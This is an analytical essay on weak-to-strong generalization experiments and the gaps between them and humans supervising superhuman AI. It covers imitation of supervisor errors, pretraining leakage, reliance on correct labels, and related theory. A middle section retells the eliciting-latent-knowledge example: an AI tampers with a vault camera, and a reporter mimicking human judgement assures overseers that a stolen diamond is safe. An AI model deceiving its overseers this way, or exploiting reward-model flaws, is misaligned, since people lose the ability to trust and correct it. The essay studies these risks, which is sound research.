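Burns and colleagues spread their caveats across the main text, a list of future work and an appendix. They named only two disanalogies, both about the student model's pretraining data.

Imitation saliency is how easily the student can predict its supervisor. A future model will probably have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it on their own judgements, it might learn to answer as they would, even when they are wrong. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so they may have avoided their supervisors' mistakes partly because those mistakes were hard to copy. Burns and colleagues add that small models may make different kinds of errors from people. This is a separate difference, because a student could predict two supervisors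 equally well and still be misled more by one of them.

Pretraining leakage means that the student may have already learned about the tasks from human writing before the weak supervisor trained it. The language tasks include simple science questions, and GPT-4 had very likely read similar questions, with answers, on the internet, so the supervisor only had to get it to repeat what people had already written. A model can't learn superhuman abilities by reading human demonstrations. It may learn them indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning, and Burns and colleagues think that such abilities may be harder to elicit. They also suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of finetuning, because a prompt works best when the task resembles something the model has read.

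"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the more general concern that future models may have different inductive biases from today's. Inductive biases are the tendencies that determine which of the many patterns consistent with its training data a model learns. A student that beats its supervisor has learned the intended pattern rather than the one that best fits the supervisor's labels, and a model with different biases might not do so.

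The list of future work includes two more gaps. Burns and colleagues want to extend the experiments to complicated generative tasks, in which the model generates content instead of classifying it. They also ask whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when used for reinforcement learning. Even if it is accurate on ordinary test examples, it may give high scores to some bad outputs, and the model being trained could learn to produce them.

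The appendix sets out a plan in which developers would use weak-to-strong training, along with other methods, to align the first model capable of automating alignment research. That model would then work out how to align its far more capable successors. The plan depends on six assumptions, and Burns and colleagues added a seventh in 2024. The table lists every item and the direction in which they expected it to bias their results.

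| Difference or assumption | Where it appears | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|
| Future models may copy human errors more easily than students copy small models (imitation saliency) | Named disanalogy | Results too optimistic |
| People may make different kinds of errors from small models | Main text | None given |
| The tested skills already appear in human text (pretraining leakage) | Named disanalogy | Results too optimistic, especially for prompting |
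| People or stronger models wrote some of the text for generative finetuning | Main text | None given directly, but likened to pretraining leakage |
| Future models may have different inductive biases | Main text | None given |
| Nobody will have correct labels for evaluating methods | Footnote | None given |
| The tasks are simpler than complicated generative work | Future work | None given |
| Nobody optimised a model against the learned reward | Future work | None given |
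| Base models have no long-term goals and do not deceive their trainers | Assumption of the plan | None given |
| The elicited concepts withstand optimisation, or do not need to | Assumption of the plan | None given |
| Concepts that people care about, such as honesty, come naturally to future models | Assumption of the plan | None given |
| AI improves gradually enough for people to use somewhat superhuman models before far more capable ones arrive | Assumption of the plan | None given |
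| Moderately superhuman models are enough to solve alignment, for example across a gap of four orders of magnitude in compute | Assumption of the plan | None given |
| Nobody has to settle what human values are first | Assumption of the plan | None given |
| People use aligned AI wisely | Assumption of the plan, added in 2024 | None given |

Wherever Burns and colleagues state a direction, they expect the experiments to make weak supervision look better than it will be. They leave the direction blank in several different kinds of case. Human errors could be easier or harder for a student to copy than a small model's errors, so the direction there is open. Optimising against a reward model is very unlikely to make it more reliable, so they could have stated a direction for that difference. The question of bias hardly applies to most of the plan's assumptions. For example, the plan would fail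 if people misused aligned AI, even if every PGR in the study were accurate.

None of the listed differences would make the experiments too pessimistic, but at least one other difference might. The small model labels its examples alone, whereas people could question an AI assistant before answering, as participants in the sandwiching experiment did. Burns and colleagues describe such help as complementary to their approach but do not list its absence as a difference. If that help improved the labels, real supervisors might do better than these results suggest. But their labels might also contain the assistant's mistakes.

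### Advice for later experiments

In another appendix, Burns and colleagues discuss how to study a problem that does not exist yet. Besides listing disanalogies, they recommend stating every assumption behind a result, because different safety plans often depend on the same few assumptions without anyone noticing. A finding that holds when researchers vary those assumptions is more likely to hold for future models, whatever they are like.

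Burns and colleagues began testing the two disanalogies they had named. Students gained almost nothing over their supervisor when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, while image models that had never seen a label during pretraining still outperformed their supervisor. They did not test the reinforcement learning step or generative tasks more complicated than writing a chess move. They also suggested having primary-school children supervise the strongest models, to see whether human supervisors give similar results.

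They also advise preferring finetuning to prompting, because a prompt tends to make the model continue as a human text would, while finetuning tends to make it output what it has learned, however it learned it. By that reasoning, a technique that scores slightly lower today could be the better one to develop.

Burns and colleagues also treat practical usefulness as a check, and would take it as a sign that the research is on the wrong track if weak-to-strong methods never helped with current models. But they warn that safety researchers too often put immediate usefulness ahead of resemblance to the target case. Wen and colleagues tested the usefulness of one of their agents' best methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did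 not elicit the larger model's preferences well enough, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two responses.

Finally, Burns and colleagues wanted researchers to revise the setup as they learn what advanced models look like. They designed it around pretrained language models and planned to change it if those stopped being the dominant kind. The shift towards reinforcement learning that Lambert describes is relevant because Burns and colleagues thought this training might give models abilities that are hard to elicit. The strong student in Wen and colleagues' 2026 experiments was still a base model.

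## When does a difference between the test and the real case undermine a conclusion?

A difference between the test and the real case undermines a conclusion only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. Bowman and colleagues and Burns and colleagues together acknowledged about twenty differences, assumptions and limitations, but the number matters little, because any experiment differs in countless ways from the case it represents.

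For example, Burns and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers in their language datasets, but real questions won't be balanced this way. This difference hardly affects the finding that students beat their supervisors after plain finetuning, because plain finetuning doesn't use the balance. It casts some doubt on the results with the confidence loss, which relies on the balance to set its threshold. Two simpler losses that also rewarded confident predictions did badly when one answer was much more common than the other.

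### Which differences count

Many similarities and differences between two cases are irrelevant to the conclusion of an argument from analogy. This is a problem for an older view, on which the argument's strength depends on overall similarity, so that every difference weakens it a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces that view to Aristotle and Hume.

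Philosophers sort the features of an analogy with terms that John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921 and Mary Hesse later used. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, known differences make up the negative analogy, and features that may or may not carry over make up the neutral analogy. In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor's lower ability belongs to the positive analogy, and the experimenters' access to correct labels belongs to the negative analogy. The inductive biases of future models belong to the neutral analogy because nobody knows yet whether they will differ from those of today's models.

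Hesse held that an analogy fails once someone shows that the two cases differ in an essential property. For instance, physicists had modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's account this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a property is essential depends on what someone is trying to infer.

Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so a mathematician might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is reasonable even though a box has an extra dimension. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes to assess such a guess by listing what the proof for rectangles uses and asking whether boxes are known to lack any of it. Anything they are known to lack would be a critical disanalogy.

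Experiments often come with an explanation of their results, though not a proof. Burns and colleagues suggest that students beat their supervisors because the students already know a good deal about the task and find the supervisors' mistakes hard to copy. If so, we should check whether both would hold in the real case. The two disanalogies they name, pretraining leakage and imitation saliency, concern these features, which is a good reason to take them more seriously than most other disanalogies.

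Some philosophers of science judge scientific models in the same way, by asking whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A climate model whose ocean has no currents can't show how currents will change as the planet warms, but it may be good enough for other questions. Its success on those questions wouldn't be a reason to trust it about currents.

### Five conclusions

People could use the experiments to support at least five conclusions, and these depend on different features.

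| Conclusion | What it states | Weak-to-strong result | Closest sandwiching result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Students can outperform the supervisors who train them | Students beat their supervisors "in virtually all settings that we studied" | People with the assistant beat both unaided people and the assistant alone |
| Insufficiency | Naive training on weak labels is not enough to bring out what the student can do | Reward models usually recovered about 10% of the gap | People accepted false claims and stayed below the expert estimates |
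| Ranking | Method A works better than method B | For the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% | None, since the experiment did not compare oversight methods |
| Magnitude | A method recovers a certain share of the gap | GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Assistance added 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY |
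| Sufficiency | A method is good enough for the target case | None; Burns and colleagues call their methods "proofs-of-concept" | None; Bowman and colleagues say their results do not justify it |

The students beat their supervisors in the experiments, regardless of any disanalogy. A disanalogy can only undermine the inference from that result to the case where people supervise a model more capable than they are.

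The claim that a method produces some gain requires the least similarity between the test and the real case, since even a small gain would support it. A ranking of methods can still hold if a difference affects them all about equally, but an estimate of the gain's size cannot. The estimated share of the performance gap recovered already varies within the weak-to-strong experiments, from about half in the paper's introduction to about a quarter for the most unequal pair of models.

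Whether a method is sufficient in the real case depends on every feature that could make it fail there, including ones nobody has listed. Burns and colleagues therefore write that strong benchmark results alone could never provide the trust that high-stakes uses require. They also want to understand when and why a method works.

### How to compare a test with something nobody has seen

To apply the rule, researchers have to know something about the target case. This leads to a problem called the extrapolator's circle, which Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) attributes to LaFollette and Shanks (1996) and Daniel Steel (2008).

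Suppose that X causes Y by way of Z in one population, and researchers want to know whether X also causes Y in a second. If they confirmed that X causes Z and Z causes Y in the second population, they would have their answer without studying the first. Similarly, researchers could show that weak-to-strong results carry over by confirming that a future model trained on human labels outperforms the people who wrote them, but if they could confirm that, they would not need the experiments with small models.

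Steel proposes avoiding the circle by comparing only part of the causal chain. His example is aflatoxin B1, a toxin from mould that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Species differ in how they metabolise the toxin, so researchers could not assume that it affects people as it affects animals. Steel argues that instead of tracing the whole process in people, they could check a late stage that any effect on the cancer must pass through. If the toxin's effect reaches that stage in people too, no earlier difference has blocked it. Khosrowi notes that at least one critic doubts this escapes the circle.

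In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor influences the student only through its labels. The many differences between people and small models therefore matter here only if they lead to different labels. Researchers can check this by collecting labels from both on hard questions with known answers and comparing the mistakes.

This shortcut doesn't help with the student. A future model may respond to the same labels differently because of what it learned before it saw them, and nobody can examine that model yet. Khosrowi argues that Steel's method has the same limitation in economics, where researchers usually want to predict a policy's effect in a place where nobody has tried it. In the aflatoxin case, by contrast, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred.

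Khosrowi's example is a programme that gives out free bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets work if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people use them for fishing. Statistics from a region that has never had free nets can't show how people there would use them. Researchers could test whether the nets' insecticide works on mosquitoes from that region and ask residents what they would do with a net. Khosrowi thinks such evidence could help, although people may misjudge or misreport what they would do.

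AI researchers can also test parts of the target case, for example by training today's most capable models on labels from people. But they can learn less by asking questions. A developer could ask a model whether it would repeat its supervisor's mistakes, but would need some reason to trust the answer, which is the problem supervision was meant to solve.

### When a flattering test gives a poor result

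Researchers can sometimes draw a conclusion without knowing how large a difference is, as long as they know which way it pushes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from astrobiology. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, which makes ancient Mars less like Antarctica. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

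The same reasoning applies to PGR. Let r be the PGR that a method reaches in an experiment, and r* the PGR it would reach in the target case. Then

r = r* + b

where b is the combined effect of all the differences between the two. If b is positive, the experiment flatters the method and r* must be lower than r. A poor result then sets an upper limit on performance in the target case. A good result sets no lower limit, since b could account for any part of it.

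Burns and colleagues expect both of the disanalogies they name to make the results look better than they would in the real case. If they are right, and no other difference has the opposite effect, naive finetuning of reward models would recover less than 10% of the gap in the real case. The 50% that GPT-4 recovered on language tasks might fall to 40% or to nothing. Differences like these therefore weaken the conclusions that an effect exists, that it has a certain size, or that a method is sufficient, but they strengthen the conclusion that a method is insufficient.

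But the argument depends on the combined effect of the differences, and some may make the experiments harder than the real case. Besides questioning an AI assistant, people in the real case can take their time, use tools and consult each other before they label anything. If these advantages outweigh the differences that inflate the results, b is negative, and a poor result no longer sets an upper limit on real performance.

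The reward-model result holds up fairly well against this objection. PGR stayed low even with more capable supervisors that were not much smaller than the student. Better human labels would probably make the student more accurate, but there is little sign that they would close much more of the remaining gap. They might if human mistakes are easier for a student to ignore than a weak model's mistakes.

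The sandwiching experiment is harder to interpret this way. Showing participants the correct answers may have made assistance look better than it would be in the target case, while the lack of retraining may have made it look worse. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

It also matters which number a difference inflates. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 66% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.3. If some advantage of the test raises the student to 68% and the ceiling to 90%, PGR falls to 0.27 even though both models score higher, because the student gains only 2 points while the ceiling gains 10. To use the argument for PGR, researchers need to know that a difference inflates PGR itself, not just the scores.

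A difference between the test and the real case can undermine a ranking of methods if it favours one method over another. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning on the weak supervisor's labels with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a handful of examples with those labels in its prompt and receives no further training. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat plain finetuning. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, so that order might be reversed in the target case. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally beat prompting. If their suspicion is right, this second ranking is safer than the first, because finetuning came out ahead even though leakage favoured prompting.

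Even a very poor result is evidence only against the method that produced it. Wen and colleagues' AI agents later recovered nearly all of the performance gap on a different set of human preferences, though they used scores based on correct labels.

### Correct labels as a test of the rule

Whether it matters that nobody will have correct labels in the target case depends on what Burns and colleagues used them for.

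The most obvious use was to score the finished students. This is harmless, because a student learns the same things whether or not someone marks its answers afterwards. Existence needs nothing more from the labels. (The supervisors had themselves learned from correct labels, which may have made them better or worse than people would be, but that concerns the quality of the supervisor.)

Correct labels undermine a conclusion more when they influence the training. The clearest case is early stopping, which means ending training before the planned finish. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. In reward modelling, this happened well before the student had gone through the training examples once. Someone with correct labels can stop training when accuracy peaks, but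 a real supervisor could only measure how well the student agrees with the weak labels on held-out examples. That agreement can keep rising while accuracy falls.

Burns and colleagues measured how much using the correct labels to decide when to stop training improves results. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. In reward modelling, it added about 5 points over training to the end. They call this "cheating" and say it is not a valid method. Their best scores may also be slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value.

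The main results in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" did not rely on correct labels to decide when to stop training. The main language experiments used the weak labels for this, and the chess and reward modelling experiments trained for a fixed period. The exception is the performance gap recovered (PGR) of 30–40% with generative finetuning, which is therefore a poor estimate of what a supervisor without correct labels could achieve. An error of 5 to 15 points is serious when estimating how much of the gap a method recovers, particularly if it recovers only 10% or 20%.

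The same cheating supports the conclusion that naive finetuning is insufficient. Five extra points would raise the share of the gap that a typical reward model recovers from about 10% to about 15%, so naive finetuning did badly on this task even with help that no real supervisor could have.

Using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training would also have changed the comparison between methods, though probably not which one did better. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, this form of cheating raised PGR by about 15 points for naive finetuning but only about 5 for the confidence loss, which already reduced the copying of mistakes. Using it for both methods would therefore have narrowed the difference between them by roughly 10 points, but the confidence loss led by about 55 points for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

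Researchers can also use correct labels, less visibly, to decide which methods to develop. The ranking of methods on language tasks is quite well protected against this because Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They tuned settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets. The confidence loss improved results on most of the 22 datasets, so its success extended beyond those eight, and its largest reported gain was with GPT-4 as the student.

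The choice of method is less well tested for chess and reward modelling, because each was a single task and there was no second task of the same kind on which to confirm it. The held-out language tasks also resembled the ones used for development, with short questions and known answers. A developer in the target case could also choose a method on tasks with known answers, but would then have to use it on tasks without them, which may be a much larger step.

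The missing labels most weaken the claim that a method is sufficient. Even if a method worked perfectly, developers would need a way to verify that before relying on the student. Burns and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error rate without correct labels. Until someone can, a developer might train an excellent student and be unable to tell it apart from one that had learned its supervisor's mistakes.

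## Will a stronger model copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Plain finetuning rewards a student for matching all of its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited training data, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. Their students trained only briefly on limited data, and nearly all outperformed their supervisors.

Imitation saliency is the worry that a model with human supervisors would imitate them much more closely than strong models imitate weak ones in weak-to-strong experiments, because it has read so much human writing. A model finetuned on human judgements can fit them by working out the correct answer to each question or by predicting the labeller's answer. The second fits the labels better wherever the labeller makes a predictable mistake.

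### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this worry two years before the weak-to-strong experiments. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each plan it considers, and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that swapped the diamond for a fake, or tampered with the camera, could produce footage that looks fine.

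The system has to account for the tampering to predict that footage correctly, so the information is somewhere inside it. Christiano and colleagues consider training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It would be trained on simple plans, for which people can supply correct answers, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones.

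This training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. They agree on every simple plan. When a plan makes the footage show the diamond in place after it is gone, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

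When the labels on simple plans are all correct, the translator and the human simulator both match every label, so the labels favour neither reporter. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 1,000 examples, a perfect translator matches 950 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem arises without them. Weak-to-strong experiments include them because the supervisor labels hard questions as well as easy ones.

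This argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, regardless of how likely that situation is. Which reporter a real model would learn also depends on which is easier to learn, and experiments can provide some evidence about that.

### How much the students copied

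Burns and colleagues measured how often each student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that always answers correctly will agree with it on 70% of the questions. A student that agrees on 80% must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions, which is a third of the questions the supervisor got wrong.

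With naive finetuning, the students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This was true for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for models of all sizes. So the students copied some mistakes, though not enough to cancel their gains elsewhere.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since the larger models had more capacity to fit the labels and training rewarded them for doing so. Earlier research on training one model to reproduce another's predictions had similarly found that the model often copies less well than its size would suggest.

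Larger models tend to copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes in weak-to-strong experiments, but this trend may not carry over to human supervisors. When the supervisor is a small model, a larger student has more reason to disagree with a wrong label because it knows more of the right answers. However, it has had hardly any more practice than a smaller student at predicting the supervisor. With human supervisors, both abilities would improve together, because the training text that teaches a model more about the world also teaches it more about people. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, naive finetuning will work less well on the one that is better at imitating the supervisor.

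The confidence loss, which lets a student keep its own answer when it conflicts with a label, reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it was trained on.

### Mistakes that a student can predict

Burns and colleagues wanted to separate how many mistakes a supervisor makes from how easily a student can copy them, so they built a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly. They trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of one mid-sized model as it read science questions. The supervisor used only the first part of the list of activations, while the student used the whole list. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest.

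The student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, although it had extra information it could have used to correct some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Next, the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with the correct ones and flipped some at random until the error rate matched the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor whose errors the student could imitate. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor, so it had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

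Random errors do little harm because a student can't tell which labels they will affect. If a supervisor applies the right rule to a random nine in ten questions and a wrong rule to the rest, a student that can only follow one of the two rules will learn the right one, since it fits most of the labels. A more flexible student might learn the nine-to-one mixture, but its most likely answer to any question would still follow the right rule. Errors do more harm when a student can tell from the question itself that the supervisor will get it wrong.

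Burns and colleagues tried adding random noise to a small model's labels to make them harder to imitate. Students did imitate the labels less well, especially early in training, but they didn't become more accurate. This may be because the noise left the supervisor's systematic mistakes just as consistent as before.

A further experiment used six sets of labels with the same overall accuracy. One came from the small model as usual. For the others, the researchers took correct labels and flipped them

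- at random,
- on the longest questions,
- on the shortest questions,
- where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or
- where that strong model was most confidently correct.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the six sets. Students learned the mistakes on long questions much faster than the small model's mistakes, presumably because length is easy to detect. Students given random errors often kept improving throughout.

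Knowing that human labellers are 70% or 90% accurate would not be enough to predict how much a student could gain from their labels. Using random errors in an experiment would make the results look too good, so Burns and colleagues warn against it. Human errors are surely not random, but they may or may not closely resemble a small model's errors.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

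In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's labels by repeating the verdict instead of predicting it.

| Average PGR | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Supervisor's verdict added to each question | 0.002 (± 0.003) | 0.046 (± 0.108) |

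The questions were otherwise the same, and the students had the same knowledge from pretraining as before, but copying the supervisor was now trivially easy. That change removed nearly all of the improvement. Pretrained knowledge therefore can't fully explain the original result, which also depended on the supervisor being hard for the students to copy. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is so uncertain that it might have been zero.

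The test can't show how much a model would gain from human labels. A model would have to infer a labeller's verdict from what it knows about people, since the verdict won't be printed next to each question. It would sometimes infer wrongly, because people make careless slips and disagree with each other. The two rows of the table are perhaps best read as examples of very easy and fairly hard imitation. Human labels probably fall somewhere between them, but the test doesn't show where.

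A closer test would include a large amount of the small model's writing in the student's pretraining data, so that the student learned about its supervisor roughly as future models will learn about us. Researchers could vary the amount and measure how quickly PGR falls. This would take far more compute than adding a sentence to a prompt, because they would have to pretrain the student again for each amount.

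### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a link between imitation and improvement. They use the term misfit for how far the trained student's answers are from its supervisor's. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is no larger than the supervisor's error minus the misfit:

error(student, truth) ≤ error(supervisor, truth) − misfit(student, supervisor)

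In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A student with no misfit gives the same answers as its supervisor, so it can't have improved.

The theorem applies to tasks with numerical answers, where the error is the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Suppose a supervisor gives scores of 12 and 16 to two essays that both deserve 10. Its squared errors are 4 and 36, so its average error is 20. Now suppose the student's internal representation of the two essays is identical, so it has to give them the same score. The closest it can get to the supervisor's scores is 14 for both. Its error is then 16, which is exactly the supervisor's error of 20 minus the student's misfit of 4.

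The student has copied the supervisor's habit of scoring too high, but not its inconsistency between the two essays, which the student was unable to copy. If the supervisor had given 8 and 12 instead, the student would have settled on 10, the correct score. If the student could detect whatever difference between the essays led the supervisor to score them differently, it would have learned 12 and 16 and been no more accurate than the supervisor.

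In the proof, each possible set of answers is a point, and the error is the squared distance between points. The points the student could learn to reach make up a region, and training takes the student to the point in this region closest to the supervisor's labels. If the region is convex, meaning that any blend of two points in it is also in it, then the lines from the student to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem, extended to such angles, gives the inequality.

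This relies on three assumptions. The student's region has to be convex, which is true if training changes only the model's last layer but not necessarily if it changes the whole network. The student has to find the best possible fit to the labels. The truth also has to lie within the student's region, meaning that some version of the student would answer every question correctly.

High misfit is a good sign only if there is already reason to think the student is the better model. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

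Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with looser assumptions, in which the student comes close to the truth without reaching it and learns from a limited sample. This version adds error terms to the limit on the student's error, and these can be too large to ignore. In one of their experiments, they trained a strong model to predict a chemical property of molecules eight times, each time on labels from a different weak model. Without the extra terms, the student's error should have been at most the weak model's error minus the misfit. It was higher in all eight cases, by between 0.04 and 0.17 on errors of a little over 1. The student for which this limit was lowest was still the most accurate of the eight.

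In the target case, a developer could measure misfit without correct labels by comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's. If misfit were close to zero, the developer would know that the student had learned little beyond what its supervisor could provide. But choosing between students with different supervisors, as in the chemistry experiment, also requires measuring each supervisor's own error, which takes correct labels.

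Most of the weak-to-strong tasks have yes-or-no answers rather than numerical ones, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theorem to classification and defines misfit as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

### Mistakes from shared features

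Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, ask which of a supervisor's errors the student will inherit. In their model, the supervisor has learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so its answers contain some noise. The supervisor and student each use a set of features to do the task, and these sets may overlap. The student inherits the noise that comes through the shared features no matter how many labels it trains on, but the rest fades as the number of labels grows.

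For example, a supervisor might identify a car's make by its design, while the student goes by the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about design would then look almost like random noise to the student, and they would average out over many cars.

If the supervisor uses d_w features, the student uses d_s, the overlap is d_o and the student trains on N labels, the student ends up with this share of the supervisor's noise:

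[d_o + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_o)] / d_w

In one set of simulations, the supervisor used 200 features and the student 100. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives the student about 6% of its supervisor's noise when 10 features overlap and about 46% when 90 do. Dong and colleagues also cite extensive experiments by another group in which students gained less from supervisors that resembled them.

The formula covers only noise. When the supervisor had little noise and more of its error came from being unable to represent the task properly, the student sometimes failed to beat it.

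Under these theories, the perfect imitation that Burns and colleagues expect with unlimited data happens only if the student can represent the supervisor's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues' student gains even with unlimited data, because its region does not include the supervisor's answers. A future model that has read most of what people have written will probably be able to represent many human mistakes, and will share many of the features people rely on. Both theories would then predict a smaller gain than today's experiments show, for the same reason that the linear classifier gained so little.

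### Helping the student trust itself

EleutherAI compares learning from weak labels to weighing evidence against prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because those rules produced them. The student can learn the truth instead of the rules only because its prior favors the truth much more strongly. On this view, a remedy should make the student rely more on its prior and less on the labels.

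EleutherAI tried several ways of doing this with its 8-billion-parameter student. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. The copy should do no worse than the first student even if it imitated these labels perfectly, and it might do better. EleutherAI ran two rounds of this and found no consistent improvement.

It also tried a loss that rewards confidence without first rounding the student's answers to yes or no, and another that trains only on examples where the student is still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than ordinary training.

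In other tests, EleutherAI used the supervisor's labels to train simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations. It then used the classifiers to answer the questions directly, to replace the labels, or to discard the tenth of the training examples where classifier and supervisor disagreed most. These methods did better than the ordinary student on a few datasets but poorly on many others.

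EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. That is possible, though it would mean the remaining gap to the ceiling consists mostly of things the ceiling model learned from its correct labels. The remedies might also have failed because a student of this size was not copying many avoidable mistakes. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about their own failed attempts to prevent overfitting, which they think could help more with students that fit the weak labels well. EleutherAI cautions that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

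### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Supervisors with systematic faults are closer to human supervisors than those with random errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that have learned to rely on a misleading cue. If nearly all the cows in the training photos stand in pastures and nearly all the camels in deserts, a model may learn to identify the animal by the background. It will then do badly on the minority of photos that break this pattern, such as those of cows in deserts.

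In one theoretical analysis, whether a student beats its supervisor depends heavily on how common a minority group is in the data that trained the supervisor and in the data the supervisor labels for the student. If the group's share is the same in both, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor. If the shares differ, the student may not, even with unlimited labels. For example, if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, the student can end up worse than its supervisor when the minority and majority look different enough.

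Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with supervisors and students of several designs. The minority group made up at most 5% of the original training data. When supervisors were trained on this lopsided data, their students gained if the students' own data was equally lopsided, but gained less as the researchers made it more balanced.

Liu and colleagues describe this as surprising, since balanced data is a common remedy for this kind of bias. But here the labels come from a supervisor that mislabels cows in deserts, so adding more of these photos probably adds more wrong labels that follow a clear pattern. Adding more minority examples did help the student when the supervisor had learned from balanced data.

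This kind of mismatch seems likely in the target case. People learn to judge from examples they can check, but they would then have to label a model's work, which would include many examples unlike those.

The remedy Liu and colleagues propose is to train the student a second time, using only the examples about which it is most confident. They also switch to a loss that punishes strong disagreement with a label less severely:

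(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives the label a 1% chance, the usual cross-entropy penalty is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. Setting q to 1 reduces the penalty to 0.99 and caps it at 1. Training therefore pushes the student less strongly toward labels it gives a very low probability.

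The second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On a set of bird photos, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose by about 21% in relative terms. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on their language models and found no improvement. Selecting confident examples may explain part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues kept that selection and compared the two losses, the new loss raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

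These experiments only partly capture imitation saliency, which is how easily a student can learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes, because the theory assumes that the student separates the animal from the background better than its supervisor does. A future model might represent a human bias in more detail than the people who have it. The image experiments also trained only the last layer of each model, which limits what a student can learn to copy.

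### What easy imitation would change

If future models can predict human errors well, this would most weaken conclusions about how much of the performance gap they can recover. With the confidence loss, PGR was 0.8 or 0.046 on nearly the same questions, depending on how easy it was to copy the supervisor. Until researchers know how well a very capable model can predict human labelling errors, a PGR measured with a small model as supervisor is a poor estimate of what human supervisors could achieve.

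The claim that a student can outperform its supervisor is less threatened, at least in a weak form. Human labels contain slips and disagreements that nobody could predict from the question, and a student can average these out, as the linear classifier did with the random flips. It could then be more accurate than any one labeller who is making more slips than usual. But it might do no better than people's settled opinion, which wouldn't be enough for a developer who wants help with code that nobody understands.

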